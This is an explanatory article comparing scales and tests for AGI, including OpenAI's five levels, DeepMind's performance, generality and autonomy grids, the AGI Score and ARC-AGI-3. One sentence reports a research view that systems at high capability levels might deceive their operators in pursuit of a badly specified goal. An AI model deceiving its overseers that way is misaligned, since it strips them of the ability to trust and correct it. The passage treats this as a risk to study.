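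It is less clear whether the scale guided OpenAI's research. Altman also said at DevDay that the company had to "follow the science", that its guesses about where things were going were often wrong, and that it would change all its plans if something unexpected began to work. He admitted that a couple of years earlier, OpenAI had not expected the approach behind o1 to work as it did. Earlier that day, one of the podcast's hosts had asked Michelle Pokrass, who worked on OpenAI's interface for developers, how she would design it for each successive level. She answered that her team started with the most basic capabilities and built on them as they proved useful, and she did not discuss the levels. These remarks make the scale look more like a way of describing progress than a research plan, though it could still be useful as a description.

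### The argument that o1 had passed the educated adult

The best argument for Altman's placement of o1 came from outside the company, in *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’* (AI Explained, 2024), a video published within two days of DevDay. The presenter thinks it had become easier to find a reasoning problem that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than one that the adult passes and o1 fails. He grants that o1 made plenty of embarrassing mistakes, but replies that people do too.

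Under this argument, whether o1 solves problems at a human level depends on its overall performance, so it doesn't have to be better than people at everything. A chess player can lose some games to a weaker opponent and still be the better player. Similarly, a list of o1's mistakes does not show that it is below the human level. A critic has to show that its failures are more common or more serious than those of the people it is compared with.

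The presenter had an unusual reason to take the opposite view, because he had created SimpleBench, a benchmark on which people outperformed the models of the day. He had found it harder to make such a benchmark than one on which models outperformed people. He also cited scientists who had been impressed by o1, including a mathematics professor who got a new proof from o1-mini in 43 seconds and considered it more elegant than the human one. The presenter acknowledged that most of this evidence was anecdotal.

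He also had to account for o1-preview's score of only 7.7% on SciCode, a benchmark in which models write code for real scientific research problems. Its 80 main problems break down into 338 smaller ones, and a model must combine its solutions to the smaller problems correctly to get credit for a main one. Some of the problems draw on methods from Nobel Prize-winning studies. He argued that SciCode was a better test of level 4 than of level 2, since the average person could not do it either. This defence is reasonable under the short wording, and also under the doctorate wording if "basic" excludes problems this hard.

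Still, how easily someone can find a problem depends on where they look. Textbooks and competitions contain many questions that an educated adult fails for lack of training, and o1 improved most on questions of this kind. Nobody has compiled a similar supply of problems that every adult can solve, because there is seldom a reason to write them down. Counterexamples may therefore have been hard to find partly because people had only begun to look. The argument also compares o1 with "an educated adult", so even if it succeeds, it supports the short wording of level 2 and does not settle how o1 compares with people who have doctorates.

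### The missing AGI

The day after Bloomberg's report, Goldman raised an obvious objection to the scale: AGI appears nowhere on it. Neither does superintelligence. A reader can't tell whether AGI arrives at level 5, at level 4 when an AI helps invent a cure for cancer, or at some level 6 that OpenAI had not announced. Goldman wrote that there was no way of knowing how close level 2 would put OpenAI to AGI, and she suspected that the ambiguity was deliberate. A company "on the cusp" of the second of five levels seems to be keeping up with its rivals without alarming anyone.

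Other readers had to guess which level counted as AGI. Tom's Guide put it at level 5, and Quartz implied the same by describing OpenAI as four steps away from human-level AI. AI Explained considered that a very high bar, and suggested that a machine would meet many people's idea of AGI well before it could do the work of a whole organization. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the higher levels describe superintelligence, and that even level 2 arguably meets the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of "speed superintelligence", a mind just like a human one but faster. The point about level 2 is weak, because Bostrom was describing a whole intellect, and a system that solves basic problems quickly may lack most of a human mind's other abilities.

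OpenAI can reply to Goldman that it had a good reason to leave AGI off the scale. If the word is overloaded, attaching it to one of the levels would revive the dispute the scale was meant to avoid, and readers can still decide for themselves which level deserves the name. This is a good answer for a scale meant only to describe progress. It is less satisfactory for OpenAI, which had made other commitments that would eventually require a yes-or-no judgment about AGI, including an agreement with Microsoft and the Charter's promise to assist a rival that came close to building it.

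Axios made the more basic criticism that AI companies might only be moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another". "Human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI, and the two wordings of level 2 support this. But even if the term is vague, it is still an improvement because it excludes questions about consciousness, physical work and the share of jobs a machine can do, and researchers can design tests for problem solving.

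### Levels 3 and 4 since o1

The higher levels also have more than one wording. In the document Bloomberg reproduced, level 3 covers "systems that can take actions", whereas the article describes agents that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. A program that books a table would meet the first description but not the second.

OpenAI released such a program four months after DevDay. On 23 January, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent that could use its own web browser to perform tasks. In the launch video, transcribed in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Altman called it "our first agent" and defined agents as systems that can do work for people independently. He did not mention level 3 in his introduction. Reiichiro Nakano, one of the developers, kept to the older idea of a road to AGI and described the research as "removing one more bottleneck"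 on it, as Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) also reported.

Operator took a screenshot, chose an action such as a click, and then took another screenshot to see the result. In the demonstration, it found a restaurant table, filled a grocery basket from a photograph of a shopping list and searched for basketball tickets. It asked for confirmation before any important step, and the presenter took over to buy the tickets himself. On the original OSWorld benchmark, its model scored 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people. The demonstrated tasks were supervised errands of a few minutes, so one has to accept the shorter description of level 3 for Operator to support Altman's forecast that agents would follow quickly. Nakano also said that the developers had built Operator's model from GPT-4. The model wrote out a chain of thought before acting, but its origin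 makes it a doubtful example of o1 leading directly to agents.

In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent". The company does not seem to have claimed level 3, then or later, as plainly as Altman had claimed level 2.

Getting everyone to agree that an AI had reached Level 4 would be even harder. A program that checks a chemist's calculations could arguably meet the short description, "AI that can aid in invention". By Bloomberg's description, the AI must come up with innovations itself, and Altman spoke at DevDay of a system that could really increase the rate of scientific discovery. Showing such an increase would take evidence from the output of science as a whole, not just one impressive result.

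Altman still referred to the five levels in January 2025, but the company's best-known statements since then have mostly omitted them. OpenAI may still use the levels internally, and it does not seem to have withdrawn them. But at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the discussion returned to the yes-or-no question that Altman had hoped to stop asking.

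## Scales that grade performance and generality separately

OpenAI's five-level scale combines how well a model does things, how many things it can do and how independently it acts into a single rating. Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed rating these separately eight months before Bloomberg reported OpenAI's scale. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a grid of performance against generality, with a separate scale for autonomy. The proposal is usually called "Levels of AGI", from the paper's subtitle. Its eight authors include Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel. They presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which argues for a way of classifying systems and does not test any.

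### Six principles

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, including Turing's test, Gubrud's description and OpenAI's Charter, and derived six principles from them. The first is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system can count as AGI without consciousness or humanlike understanding. Under this principle, it would not matter whether o1's chain of thought is genuine reasoning or an imitation, as long as its answers are good.

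Morris and colleagues also want a definition of AGI to cover both generality and performance. They argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but isn't reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough. They are replying to people who had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could attempt so many things.

The third principle limits the tasks to cognitive ones. Physical skills make a system more general, but it can be AGI without them. It must also have "metacognitive" skills, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a person for help, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything its users will want.

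The remaining principles concern measurement. A system should count as AGI if it is capable of doing the required tasks, even if nobody has deployed it, because laws and social customs can prevent deployment. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons, even if they are harder to score than a quiz. A definition should describe a path with several stages instead of a single endpoint, as the levels of driving automation do.

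A rater can't always follow all of these at once. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, as Expert (level 3) because its pictures are better than most people can draw. They add that it may be only Competent (level 2) in practice, because most users don't know how to write prompts that get the best results. They also want benchmarks to approximate the performance people get in use, so DALL-E 2's level depends on whether the rater judges its potential or its ordinary use.

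### The grid and its percentiles

The table below shows the grid with some of the paper's examples. "None yet" was the authors' judgement when they wrote.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
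| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, percentiles rank a system against adults who already have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the paper's example, that means adults who are literate and fluent in the language. This is a lower standard than "skilled" suggests, since many of these adults rarely write anything longer than an email. Level 1 has no percentile and compares the system with unskilled people. Almost any working system would reach level 1 on a task such as translation, where an unskilled person scores zero.

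Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of September 2023 in the cell for level 1 and general scope, "Emerging AGI". They thought these models were already Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few stronger skills do not raise it. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish this mix of levels with each new model.

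"Levels of AGI" also uses its grid to sort other people's definitions. It places the view that 2023 chatbots were AGI at Emerging AGI. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits DeepMind Level 2, or "Competent AGI", which the paper considers the best match for many older ideas of AGI. The paper matches OpenAI's Charter definition to DeepMind Level 4, which requires performance in the top 1%. This is a demanding reading, because the Charter mentions no such threshold. If that reading is right, a system could reach DeepMind Level 2 and still be two levels short of what OpenAI promised to build.

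Morris and colleagues describe their examples as approximate and think that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tasks. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at level 4, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman, or level 5, on what is supposed to be the same scale. This disagreement matters little for a program that only plays Go, but a similar one would matter more for a general system near the boundary of a level that a government or a contract relied on.

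Morris and colleagues first called level 4 "Virtuoso". They now call it "Exceptional AGI", the term used in DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper by Shah and colleagues, because they think it describes the level better. A safety paper has good reason to single out this level, since Morris and colleagues think extreme risks are most likely to arise at Exceptional AGI and superintelligence, where a system might outperform its operators at many tasks and deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They expect the risks at lower levels to come mostly from how people use the system.

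### Autonomy as a choice

Because a capable system does not have to act alone, Morris and colleagues graded autonomy separately, by the relationship between the person and the machine. At Autonomy Level 0 a person does everything. At Autonomy Level 1 AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and the person stays in full control. At Autonomy Level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work, such as summarising a set of documents, but only when asked. At Autonomy Level 3 it is an equal collaborator, at Autonomy Level 4 an expert that leads while a person guides it, and at Autonomy Level 5 an agent that works entirely by itself.

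"Levels of AGI" argues that better performance "unlocks" greater autonomy but does not require it. Emerging AGI is likely to be good enough for a consultant and might do as a collaborator. Only Exceptional AGI or superintelligence is likely to be good enough for a fully autonomous agent. People could still choose less autonomy than a system can handle, or none. For example, a learner driver should practise without automation even if self-driving cars work perfectly, and some people enjoy driving.

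OpenAI's scale puts agents at level 3, immediately after reasoners. DeepMind's scales rate autonomy separately from performance, so a company could release a weak agent without having a better model, just by letting the system do more unsupervised. However, Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to work well only if a system knew when to consult a person, which is one of the metacognitive skills they wanted to test.

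### How many tasks are "most"?

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, because they thought people from many organisations and disciplines had to be involved in choosing the tasks. An invented example can still show how someone would use the grid and how much the result depends on the choices Morris and colleagues left open.

Suppose a tester wants to find a model's level. She chooses ten cognitive tasks, including a couple of metacognitive ones. For each task, she gives the model and 200 adults with the relevant skill the same work under the same conditions. For translation from French, the adults all know both languages. The model does better than 182 of the 200, which puts it at the 91st percentile for translation. She repeats this for the other nine tasks and looks up the level for each percentile. She also checks that the model does at least as well as unskilled people on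 all ten tasks.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Solving algebra problems | 95 | Expert |
| Writing a small program | 93 | Expert |
| Translating from French | 91 | Expert |
| Writing a short essay | 88 | Competent |
| Summarising a report | 78 | Competent |
| Answering factual questions | 64 | Competent |
| Planning a small project | 52 | Competent |
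| Reading a complicated chart | 41 | Emerging |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 22 | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 12 | Emerging |

She now has to decide how many tasks count as "most". If it means at least six of the ten, the model's level depends on its sixth-highest percentile, which is 64. That is between 50 and 90, so the model is a Competent AGI (DeepMind Level 2). If "most" means at least nine, the level depends on the ninth-highest percentile, which is 22, and the same model is only an Emerging AGI (DeepMind Level 1).

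The verdict changes when the tester requires eight tasks instead of seven. If she requires seven, the verdict depends entirely on project planning, where the model is at the 52nd percentile. With 200 people in the comparison, that figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a different group could easily put the model at the 49th percentile and reverse the verdict.

The paper gives conflicting guidance on how much of a benchmark a system must pass to reach a level. Morris and colleagues write that a system that passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level for practical purposes. In the same section, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite having gaps. They leave the exact number as an open research question. They also suggest that critics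 can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by identifying tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. The imaginary model would pass by the majority rule, but a critic could reject it because it fails to ask for help.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the number. If the tester replaced the two metacognitive tasks with two more programming exercises, and the model again scored 93, it would be at or above the 50th percentile on nine tasks. That would make it Competent under either rule. If she instead made the metacognitive tasks compulsory, the model would fail under either rule. Morris and colleagues emphasise these tasks but leave open whether any should be compulsory.

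A system's level also depends on whom it is compared with. Suppose that only one adult in twenty can translate from French, and that a model does better than 40% of those who can. Compared with those skilled adults, it is below the Competent level. But it also beats the 95% of adults who can't translate, so it is better than about 97% of all adults, which would make it Expert. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* restates the thresholds as the share of "people" that a system outperforms and leaves out the word "skilled". Under that version, systems would get much higher levels for specialist work.

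### Generality in degrees

Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, but their grid has only two columns for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that forecasts of a system's effects require knowing how general it is. Gabriel also works at Google DeepMind, so this is partly a disagreement within the company. Above a zero point for systems that can't do anything, they propose five degrees:

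1. Single speciality: one task, such as a single game.
2. Task domain mastery: a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
3. Multiple task domain mastery: tasks that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
4. Majority task domain mastery: most areas of human cognitive work.
5. Full generality: every cognitive task that people do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the first degree and Waymo's self-driving car the second, because driving combines several related tasks. On DeepMind's grid both would be narrow. They place both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic that could use tools such as a web browser, at the third degree. They distinguish these two models with separate grades for autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and its power to affect its surroundings.

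Their degrees are useful for deciding what kind of oversight a system needs. A specialised agent may be dangerous within its field but is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors, while a general one might. The scale is weaker as a measure of breadth alone, because "mastery" describes performance and they set no percentile for it. They credit ChatGPT-3.5 with mastery of several domains, whereas Morris and colleagues thought ChatGPT was at about the level of an unskilled person on most tasks. The fourth degree also depends on a "majority" of domains, so the tester with ten tasks would have to settle the same question again.

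Another way to fill the gap is to add a column between narrow and general AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) calls this category "Specialized Generalist Intelligence" and gives two medical systems, MedPrompt and Med-Gemini, as early examples. The category suits a system that is expert in medicine and much weaker elsewhere, but it still groups together many different mixtures of strength and weakness.

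The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism and also shows how the name "Levels of AGI" can mislead. It describes image generation and protein-structure prediction as work for "AGI systems with narrow capabilities". In the original grid, systems that do this work are narrow AI, and AGI appears only in the general column.

### A scale with numerical gates

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives a number for every requirement, which could avoid arguments about "most". The title refers to Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki's levels run from AAI-0 (fixed, scripted automation) through AAI-4 ("Full AGI") to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

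The scale covers ten qualities: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination with other agents, physical action, accuracy about the world, and economic output. The evaluator converts each raw result, r, to a score between 0 and 1 using two reference results. The lower one, L, comes from a strong existing system, and the upper one, U, might come from a team of experts. The score is (r − L) / (U − L), with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

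The evaluator then combines the ten scores with a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems because it multiplies the scores instead of adding them. If all the weights are equal and a model scores 0.9 on nine qualities and 0.1 on the tenth, its ordinary average is 0.82 but its geometric mean is about 0.72. A zero on any weighted quality makes the index zero.

A system qualifies for AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", only if its capability keeps rising, relative to the resources it uses, for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. It must revise itself in ways that an auditor can inspect. It must also keep at least 80% of its original index for a week, without human repairs, while testers change the software around it. Finally, it must reach minimum scores, such as 0.6 for autonomy, 0.5 for planning and 0.3 for generality.

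Chojecki credits an agent's self-revision only with the improvement beyond what an unchanged copy achieves. Suppose an agent rewrites its search index and its score on a set of unseen tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84, while an unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period. The evaluator credits the agent with a gain of 0.04, or less if people did part of the work.

With rules this explicit, two evaluators who use the same tests and reference points should reach nearly the same verdict, which a criterion like "most cognitive tasks" cannot guarantee. But the thresholds are chosen rather than derived from evidence about where general intelligence begins. Chojecki calls them defaults and allows each field to tighten them. The evaluator also chooses the reference points, and must publish them and keep them fixed for a period. Suppose a system's raw planning result is 60 and the lower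 reference point is 40. If the upper point is 80, the system scores 0.5 and passes the planning requirement for AAI-2. If the upper point is 100, it scores 0.33 and fails. Fixing the points in advance prevents an evaluator from adjusting them to favour a particular system, but it does not show that the points were well chosen.

Chojecki's formula also gives every system at AAI-1 an index of zero, because he defines that level as having zero self-revision, and a zero there makes the whole index zero. The index therefore can't distinguish a better AAI-1 system from a worse one. He uses synthetic experiments to illustrate where present systems fall, so it is unclear how well the gates would work on real systems.

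### Five meanings of "level two"

In *How Far Are We From AGI*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) draw on the six principles but define three levels. Level-1, "Embryonic AGI", covers systems that equal or beat people on particular benchmarks, and they put GPT-4 there. Level-2, "Superhuman AGI", can fully replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention. DeepMind's scale uses "Superhuman" for its fifth level instead. Level-3, "Ultimate AGI", can improve itself without help and may be unattainable.

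Feng and colleagues also provide a checklist of 17 characteristics, but it partly conflicts with their written description of the levels. In the text, Level-2 systems can engage in complex decision-making and might show creativity, but in the checklist both appear only at Level-3. Anyone using the scale to rate a model would have to choose which version to follow.

The table compares five things that "level two" can mean and estimates where o1 would fall on each scale.

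| Scale | Meaning of level two | Where o1 falls | On whose judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's five levels | "Reasoners": human-level problem solving | OpenAI level 2 | Altman |
| DeepMind's grid | "Competent AGI": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | DeepMind Level 1, "Emerging AGI" | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, writing about systems of around 2024 in general |
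| DeepMind's autonomy scale | "AI as a Consultant": does substantial work when a person calls on it | Autonomy Level 2 | An inference from the definition |
| Feng and colleagues | "Superhuman AGI": replaces people in real-world tasks | Level-1 | An inference from the criterion and from their rating of GPT-4 |
| Chojecki | "Self-Improving AI": revises itself and keeps improving | Below AAI-2 | An inference from the gates, since o1 did not revise itself |

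The evidence for most of these placements is weak. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made their remark about systems of around 2024 while summarizing DeepMind's scale. They mention o1 elsewhere as a model that can "think", but they did not compare it with skilled adults on a range of tasks. The rating of o1 on Feng and colleagues' scale is better supported, because the model clearly had too little autonomy to take over most jobs.

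Altman's placement is compatible with a rating of Emerging AGI, because o1 could have solved problems as well as people do and still have been below the median skilled adult at most other cognitive tasks. A reader who took his "level two" to mean DeepMind's Level 2 would have credited o1 with far more than he claimed. Reading it as level two on DeepMind's autonomy scale would understate his claim, since o1 reaches that level simply because people could ask it to do substantial work.

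### A profile instead of a rank

In a later DeepMind paper (2026), Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, propose reporting a system's strengths and weaknesses separately instead of combining them into one level. They divide cognition into ten "faculties" based on research in psychology and neuroscience.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic abilities. Perception takes in information, and generation produces text, speech or actions. Attention selects what matters, learning acquires new knowledge and skills, and memory retains them. Reasoning draws valid conclusions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and the ability to suppress a wrong response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

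In the first stage of the evaluation, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, which gives a profile of the system.

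Burnell and colleagues want to compare models with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. The earlier grid compares them with "skilled adults". A model could beat 60% of the representative sample at mathematics and still do worse than most people who use mathematics at work, so a result above the median in this test would not show that a system had reached DeepMind Level 2.

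A profile that scores each faculty separately avoids the choice between six tasks and nine. The paper describes one system that falls below the median on at least one faculty, another that is above it on all ten, and a third that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. The paper predicts that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Averaging the scores or requiring success on only most of the tasks would hide that weakness.

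But testers still have to combine the results of many tasks into a score for each faculty. They could average the results or use a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty, and the choice might move a system above or below the median. A test intended for one faculty may also measure another. Burnell and colleagues want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty, both for these reasons and because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

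They also recommend testing the whole system rather than the model alone, since companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. The score then depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test. For example, a test of memory for historical events measures how well the system searches if the harness includes a search engine. They compare treating that score as a measure of memory to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave her a calculator. Testers therefore have to decide which tools to allow for each task.

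The paper has no results for real systems. Its three profiles are hypothetical, and it identifies several areas that still lack good tests, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Its authors were working with academic researchers to build these tests. OpenAI's published results for o1 came mainly from mathematics, coding and science questions. Those bear on reasoning and problem solving, so even perfect scores would leave most of o1's profile blank.

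## Proposals for one fixed test or score

A profile like the one Burnell and colleagues propose can show where a model is weak, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer to whether the model is AGI. Some researchers therefore want to agree on a test before any system passes it, so that people don't revise the meaning of AGI whenever they see what the latest machine can and can't do. Such proposals go back to Turing, and none has won general acceptance, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Four of them are specific enough to check against current models.

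### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The comparison is with one adult, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, and the definition leaves out paid work. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost every task better and more cheaply than people.

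Hendrycks and his co-authors base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which has shaped most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis. They gave many people many kinds of test, looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly, and took each group as a sign of one underlying ability. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One list, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who is one of the co-authors, has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten domains for machines from the rest.

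Each domain is worth 10 points, and the total is the "AGI Score", with 100% meaning AGI. The points in each domain are split among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks on the other three. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt.

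| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed flights and dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
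| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil; recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
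| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

More than half of the 30-point gain came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Neither model could store new memories. Developers often work around this by putting everything the model needs, such as an entire codebase, into one very long input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", the use of a strength to make up for a missing ability, and they expect it to fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

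The paper rates only these two models, so it has no score for o1, which came between them, or for Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the paper's figures a year later. Even the score for GPT-5 has varied slightly, with *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quoting it as 58%. Some variation is likely because the definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. People grade a system themselves, using the best tests available at the time, so two careful graders may reach different totals.

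Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, and they concede that other weights would be reasonable. The score also depends on how they divided the domains. The AGI Score counts long-term storage and retrieval as two abilities, but McGrew's list treats them as one. Merging them would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 61%. Merging knowledge, literacy and mathematics instead, which all depend heavily on schooling, would lower it to about 47%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory for its own measure of generality but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with perfect cognitive marks and no sensorimotor ability would get 0.5 out of 1.

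The total can also hide a missing ability, as Burnell and colleagues warn of averages in general. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, though it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. If they had used a geometric mean, as Chojecki does, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have scored zero. These problems don't affect the definition of AGI itself, since a system at 100% has full marks in every domain under any weights, but they do mean the score can't support statements such as "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI".

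The use of human psychometrics is harder to defend. A short memory test is informative about a person because people's scores on it tend to correlate with their scores on other tasks. The same correlations may not hold for machines. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which in a person would be a rare clinical condition. Speed is also an awkward domain, because faster chips could raise a model's score without enabling it to solve any new problem. The human tests could reasonably serve only as a list of things a general mind should be able to do, but using them this way gives up much of the scientific backing that the theory was supposed to provide.

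### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI games

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues against measuring skill, because developers can produce it at almost any task with enough training data or built-in rules, as Deep Blue's makers did for chess. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. By this definition, if two players reach the same skill level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence.

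ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, applies this idea to AGI. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, including the one ARC Prize used to test o1, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need little schooling, so a solver can't get far on learned facts.

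ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they took. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, which is fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

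Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort.

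| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The same article criticises a widely quoted comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

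Both numbers are defensible. The people ARC Prize tested could remember what they had tried and why, and the adapter gives Astra a memory more like theirs. But a harness built around one company's model makes it difficult to compare models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra has not yet done.

Astra's efficiency is harder to dispute. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

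ARC Prize nevertheless says of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." It had already warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturation would not be proof of AGI. Its reason is that the games are small, always respond to an action in the same way, and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. ARC Prize describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and it is already working on a successor. A low score is good evidence that a system is not AGI, because ordinary people can solve the games, but a high score shows only that this benchmark no longer detects a gap. Chollet's definition has therefore stayed fixed while the test for it keeps changing, and no single version of the test can establish that a system is AGI.

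### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

A bet has to end in a verdict. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, made theirs on 30 December 2024. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In brief, the tasks are:

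1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel, reading beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
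6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
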